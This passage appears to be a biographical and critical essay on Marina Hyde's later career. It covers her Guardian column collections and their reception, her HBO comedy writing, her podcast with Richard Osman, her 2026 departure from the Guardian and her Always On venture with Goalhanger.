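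The book is arranged partly by date and partly by subject. According to a Goodreads reviewer, each year of politics has its own section, starting with "2016: Binfire of the Vanities", with sections on the royal family, sport and celebrities in between. The politics runs from the Brexit referendum through the pandemic to Partygate, the scandal over parties in Downing Street during lockdown. Other sections cover billionaires and "Big Guys", a category that ranges from street harassers to Supreme Court judges. Thompson had complained that *Celebrity* lacked an index. This book has one, which lists Boris Johnson under "fridge-hiding" and "death of shame".

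Most reviewers liked the book much more than Hyde did. Townsend, writing in Australia, recommended it highly. Jones thought the columns were worth rereading together as well as week by week. Patrick Freyne, who interviewed Hyde for The Irish Times, laughed on every page but also felt growing rage at the malevolence and incompetence of the people in it. Hyde suggested that readers might burn each page as they went, and offered to put a brazier on the stage at her joint event with Freyne in Dublin.

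Another Goodreads reader had a similar but less happy reaction, warning that the book was more likely to annoy people than to make them laugh. The complaint may be about the governments rather than Hyde, but the warning is fair either way. A newspaper joke about a minister relieves some of the irritation of that morning's news, but someone reading it later in a book has to be reminded of the irritation first.

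The publisher calls the book a Sunday Times bestseller, a label that reflects its place on a weekly chart and doesn't show how many copies it sold. Currie (2022), in *Off the Shelf review*, saw perhaps one empty seat in a hall for at least 300 when Hyde spoke in Sheffield on 24 October, the day Rishi Sunak won the contest to replace Truss. A longer paperback, at 528 pages, followed on 1 June 2023, according to London Review Bookshop's *What Just Happened?!*. The blurb in Perlego's *What Just Happened?!* advertises eleven new columns and "a whole THREE new prime ministers". Only Truss and Sunak had become prime minister since Faber announced the book, so the third was presumably the outgoing Johnson.

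### *What a Time to Be Alive!* (2026)

Guardian Faber published the second collection, subtitled *Scenes from a Strange Age*, on 24 September 2026 at £20, according to The Portobello Bookshop's *What a Time to be Alive!*. Tobitt described the book as Hyde's final collection from the paper. The Irish Times' *Marina Hyde's last Guardian column* (2026) identified a column published eight days after the book as her farewell.

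The new book begins roughly where the first collection stopped. The earliest events in the publisher's description are Truss's premiership, in autumn 2022, and the 2023 trial over Gwyneth Paltrow's skiing accident. The latest include the feud between Brooklyn Beckham and his parents, which became public in January 2026. Truss therefore appears at the end of the first collection's enlarged paperback and again at the start of the new book.

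Hyde's subjects have changed more than her method. The 2022 collection centred on Brexit and Johnson, and Jones noticed that Donald Trump appeared in it only briefly. The description of the new book gives prominence to Trump, his "cavalcade of henchmen" and the owners of the big technology companies. It also mentions the singer Katy Perry going into space and Bear Grylls, the television adventurer, baptising Russell Brand in the Thames. Much of this could have gone into *Celebrity*. In 2009 Hyde told the NZ Herald that the world was heading for the James Bond film in which Denise Richards plays a nuclear physicist. She expected politicians to use entertainers for decoration, but instead an entertainer became president and appointed the officials himself.

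The praise that booksellers printed with the new book, *What a Time to Be Alive!*, is for Hyde in general. Vogue called her the country's "foremost living satirist", and the writer Jon Ronson, quoted by Archway Bookshop, called her the funniest and sharpest writer on Britain's unravelling. Neither comment is about whether four more years of columns hold up as a book. Hyde recorded the audiobook herself and took a live show around Britain that September. A full-price ticket at the Sheldonian Theatre in Oxford cost £29.99, about ten pounds more than the hardback.

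### Whether the jokes keep

Eyre (2020), in *Greg Jenner's survey of celebrities through the ages*, put Hyde on a short list of people who write well about celebrity, beside Roland Barthes and Kenneth Tynan, but warned that all such writing risked becoming "instantly dated". Political comedy carries the same risk, and the publisher's description of the 2026 book shows how quickly it can date. In Audible's *What a Time to be Alive!*, readers can "meet the guy they called No-Drama Starmer", while in Archway Bookshop's version they can meet "and bid farewell to" him.

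Townsend, a reader in Australia, lacked some of the knowledge that a reader ten years later will also lack. She found most of the material familiar and looked up the rest on Google. Looking things up works less well for jokes than for facts. She quoted Hyde's description of Johnson as "a Yewtree version of Worzel Gummidge", which depends on knowing both a scarecrow from British children's television and the police investigation into sexual abuse by Jimmy Savile and other entertainers. Someone who has to look up both will understand the line but won't laugh at it. For the jokes about the Oxfam bag and the fox, which Townsend also quoted, a reader needs only a photograph of Johnson. Hyde's jokes about his appearance are among her weakest as argument, but they may well stay funny for longer than jokes that make a better argument.

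Other columns include enough context to be understood on their own. In October 2019 Johnson's government was threatening to bring almost nothing before Parliament until MPs gave it an election. Hyde wrote that ministers who thought 16- and 17-year-olds too immature to vote would "go on strike" if they couldn't have their election exactly when they wanted it. Meanwhile people of that age were missing school to make adults pay attention to the climate. A reader who has forgotten the parliamentary manoeuvre can work it out from the sentence and still see the contrast.

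Later events have improved some of the jokes and spoiled others. Hyde once wrote that Johnson's most recycled lines still brought the house down, and that the lovely thing was that "he's never buried in the rubble". In July 2022 his own ministers forced him out. The pun still works, but Hyde was also describing a man who always got away with things. The line now reads as a record of how he looked before that July, which is more or less what Hyde meant by a pin in a moment.

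The angrier columns have aged best. In October 2022, Townsend picked out Hyde's outrage at the Post Office, which had prosecuted the people who ran its branches over losses that its faulty computer system had wrongly recorded. Most of Britain came to share that outrage in January 2024, when ITV broadcast a drama about the case and the government promised a law to clear the victims.

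## Podcasting, television writing and leaving the Guardian

In the 2000s Hyde was also an occasional guest on *Newsnight Review*, BBC Two's arts discussion programme, and she later began writing television comedy. Goalhanger's *About Us* calls her "an established TV comedy writer" and names two series, *Avenue 5* and *The Franchise*. Both aired on the American channel HBO and involved Armando Iannucci, the Scottish satirist who created *Veep*.

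Hyde was one of several writers on *Avenue 5*, which ran for two series between 2020 and 2022. The show is set on a luxury space liner that an accident knocks off course, turning a cruise of a few weeks into one of several years. The captain, played by Hugh Laurie, turns out to be an actor whom the owners hired because he looked reassuring. The premise suited Hyde, who had published a book about entertainers taking on jobs they couldn't do. Her own contribution is hard to identify because writers on a show like this work as a group and rewrite one another.

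Hyde had a bigger job on *The Franchise*. HBO ordered a pilot in August 2022 and hired her as a writing executive producer, a title American television usually gives to a senior writer with some say in how the production runs. Jon Brown created the series, and Sam Mendes, who had made two James Bond films, directed the first episode. The series follows the crew of a minor superhero film in a giant studio's much longer sequence. Executives keep changing the film to suit more important ones. The first assistant director, played by Himesh Patel, has to manage the schedule, a needy cast and a director who believes he is making art.

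*The Franchise* premiered on 6 October 2024, and HBO cancelled it after one season. Reviews were mixed. Critics tended to like the cast and the details of life on a film set, but often complained that the satire came too late, when audiences were already tiring of superhero films and jokes about them were common.

The complaint is fair, though it partly reflects how slowly television is made. More than two years passed between the pilot order for *The Franchise* and its premiere, so Hyde and her colleagues had to guess in 2022 what would still deserve mockery in late 2024. With a column, she could write in a morning about something that had happened the night before, and it hardly mattered if the joke was stale by the weekend.

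### *The Rest Is Entertainment*

Hyde and Richard Osman have presented *The Rest Is Entertainment*, a podcast about the entertainment business, since November 2023. It began almost a year before *The Franchise* reached the screen. Osman spent years as a television producer and executive, became well known as co-presenter of the BBC quiz *Pointless*, and then wrote *The Thursday Murder Club*, the first in a series of best-selling crime novels. Goalhanger produces the podcast, and its other programmes include *The Rest Is History* and *The Rest Is Politics*. In most of them, two people who know a subject well talk about it as friends.

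The show normally has two episodes a week. In the first, Hyde and Osman discuss what lies behind a few stories from film, television, music, publishing or the media. In the second, they answer listeners' questions, often about how something gets made or who pays for it. Osman has sold programmes to broadcasters, so he can explain how they choose them. Hyde has spent two decades writing about celebrities and how they manage their publicity, and has some inside experience of American television.

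Talking also suits Hyde. She had always wanted her columns to sound like somebody speaking, and on a podcast she can simply speak. She loses the control she had on the page, where she could move a joke around until it worked. Osman, her co-host, may also know that the decision she is mocking had a dull commercial reason. Their conversation about a bad television programme is likely to go on to why sensible people thought it was worth making, where a column could stop at criticising it.

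The Times reviewed the show in May 2024 under a headline that called it "insidery, sarcastic and sceptical". "Insidery" could be praise or a complaint, because the hosts have the inside knowledge listeners come for by working in the industry they discuss. Osman sells novels and film rights, and Hyde has written for HBO. Sky, which sponsored the podcast in 2025, had shown both of Hyde's HBO comedies in Britain. None of this proves that either host has held back criticism of anyone. But unlike a newspaper columnist, they may have to read out an advertisement for a television company they want to criticise, and listeners can't know which stories they decided to leave out.

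According to Tobitt, Hyde and the other hosts of Goalhanger's "The Rest Is" programmes have lucrative revenue-sharing agreements, and much of the money comes from adverts they voice themselves. Advertisers like these adverts because listeners who trust a presenter may extend some of that trust to the product. A host with such an agreement earns more as the show grows, whereas a columnist's salary or fee doesn't depend on how many people read a piece.

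The size of the podcast's audience is harder to establish. Goalhanger's *Marina Hyde’s 'Always On' becomes the first creator-led media venture* (2026), the press release for her new venture, calls *The Rest Is Entertainment* "the UK's biggest entertainment podcast". Goalhanger sells the advertising, and the ranking depends on which shows count as entertainment. The company's publicity is also not always careful. The biography on its website repeats the common mistake about which awards Hyde won three years running.

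Ticket sales are better evidence of how attached people are to the company's shows in general. In September 2026 Goalhanger held its first festival, The Rest Is Fest, over three days at the Southbank Centre in London. Goalhanger (2026) reported selling 26,000 tickets for 22 live shows, an average of nearly 1,200 each. That figure covers the whole festival, so it does not measure Hyde's own following. The next day the opinion website UnHerd published an essay on the company, Lambert's *How Goalhanger seduced the bourgeoisie* (2026), whose title describes the customers as bourgeois. Hyde's Guardian readers could be described the same way, so she did not have to look for a new audience.

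### The last Guardian column

Hyde's final Guardian column appeared on 2 October 2026, just after the paper's publishing imprint released *What a Time to Be Alive!*. The headline confirmed that the column was her last and included the warning "You have exactly 24 hours to complain before my inbox self-destructs".

Tobitt's report on what Hyde did next gives no reason for her leaving the Guardian. Her nearest explanation came at the launch of Always On, when she said she was excited to be able to respond to the news "in whatever format feels right", listing writing, video, podcasts, social media and "costumed vigilantism". That is a reason for starting Always On, and she may have had other, undisclosed reasons for leaving the Guardian. Money could have been one, given what podcast hosts can earn, but she said nothing at the launch to confirm it.

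Hyde had planned her next step. Before the launch, her website invited people to leave an email address if they wanted to be the first to hear about "something new in October". This is ordinary marketing, but it also helps a columnist who leaves a newspaper to bring readers with her. Many of Hyde's readers came across her columns only because they read the Guardian. The paper kept those readers when she left, and she had to persuade them individually to follow her.

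She also gave up some of the protection she had at the Guardian, whose lawyers had defended the Elton John diary in court and answered to the Leveson Inquiry for her mistake about the Sun. Writers who publish independently have to find their own legal help.

### Always On

Ten days after the last column, Hyde and Goalhanger announced Always On with Marina Hyde. In Goalhanger's announcement, she joked that the name honoured the breakdown she expected to have from the work. The launch plans included regular written columns on Substack, a new YouTube show and original posts for social media, with audio and other formats to come later. Substack lets writers publish on their own sites and by email, and charge readers a subscription. Some online biographies call Always On a podcast, probably because Goalhanger is a podcast company. Hyde also continues to present *The Rest Is Entertainment*.

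Always On is a joint venture in which Hyde writes, performs and brings her existing audience, while Goalhanger handles creative development, production, distribution, audience research and advertising sales. Goalhanger did not announce how the partners divide the ownership or the income. It also didn't mention an editor or a libel lawyer when describing its role, though it may well provide both.

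It is the first project of Goalhanger X, a scheme for building businesses around individual "creators", people who make their own material for an online following. Goalhanger's earlier shows each started with a subject, such as history or football, and then needed presenters, whereas Hyde can choose any subject she likes for this one. Jack Davenport, who co-founded the company, said that its shows covered sport, politics, history and entertainment and that Hyde "could probably host them all". She had written about most of those subjects for the Guardian.

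Always On is risky because the whole business depends on Hyde. If she falls ill or gets bored, it has nothing to sell. *The Rest Is Entertainment* could, in theory, replace a host, and the Guardian has already carried on without her.

Writing on Always On was free at launch, with a paid tier planned that would offer members exclusive material and other benefits. That would be a change for Hyde's readers, since the Guardian doesn't put its columns behind a paywall. She has said she wants political writing to shut fewer people out, and how much she reserves for subscribers will affect that aim more than which films she refers to.

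The plans for advertisers are more awkward. Goalhanger told them that, instead of buying single adverts, brands could "become part of a connected editorial world", through options such as sponsored writing, advertising campaigns that the creator helps to devise, live events and perks for members. In *Celebrity*, Hyde had made fun of Madonna for holding a benefit for Malawi that also promoted a Gucci shop. A humorous newsletter is not a charity, and newspapers have always carried advertising too. But Always On is sold on Hyde's name, whereas the Guardian's advertisers dealt with a sales department and few of its readers would have connected a car advert with her.

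Goalhanger promised "clear editorial boundaries" for each deal but did not explain where they would lie. Davenport praised Hyde for her ability to "skewer the absurdity of a tech bro", and technology companies advertise heavily. A sponsorship deal with one would test those boundaries. Hyde would probably joke about the sponsor, as podcast presenters often do in their adverts, but jokes in a paid advert are unlikely to do the sponsor much harm.

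### The first two months

Goalhanger said that Always On would be "immediate, personal and playful". One column from the end of November illustrates this. Channel 4 planned to show a documentary on Tuesday 1 December that it had made with Huw Edwards, the former BBC newsreader who pleaded guilty in 2024 to offences involving indecent images of children. Hyde watched an advance copy and found that Edwards called her "a professional bitch". Her column, "Huw Edwards Thinks He Deserves The Airtime", was out by the Sunday before the broadcast. She wrote that her first thought had been "thanks, man", and that it meant a lot coming from a convicted child sex offender.

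The piece was immediate, and Edwards had made it personal, but it was also very like Hyde's work for the Guardian. She introduced him as "another 'complicated' man of television", putting quotation marks around a word that other people use as an excuse, as she had done with Prince Andrew's "appalled" in 2019. Sharing the column on Substack, Hyde (2026) called the film "a total waste of space about a total waste of space" and objected that Edwards was once again getting to be the loudest voice in the room. The Guardian could have printed all of this, although its editors might have had reservations about running a columnist's reply to an insult aimed at her.

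About fourteen hours after she posted it, that note had 330 likes and 22 replies. Those numbers are modest for someone with her following, but they are a poor measure of readership because most people who get a column by email read it without liking or replying. No subscriber figure for Always On was public by early December 2026, so it is too soon to say how many Guardian readers have followed her. It is also too soon to know how many will pay, because there is nothing to pay for yet.

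Channel 4 then cancelled the documentary at the last minute. Dunt (2026), a political journalist, argued in *Channel 4 made the wrong call*, also published on Substack, that the channel should have shown it, though he did not claim that it was good. He complained that politicians and the media had become furious about a programme that hardly anyone had seen, and that people were adopting the opinions of those they usually trusted, including columnists.

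Hyde had seen the film, so she at least had a basis for her view. For most of her career, she had commented on events that other journalists had already reported, and a reader who doubted her could check the news pages. This time she was one of the few people who could describe the programme, and once Channel 4 withdrew it, her readers could not watch it and decide whether she had been fair.
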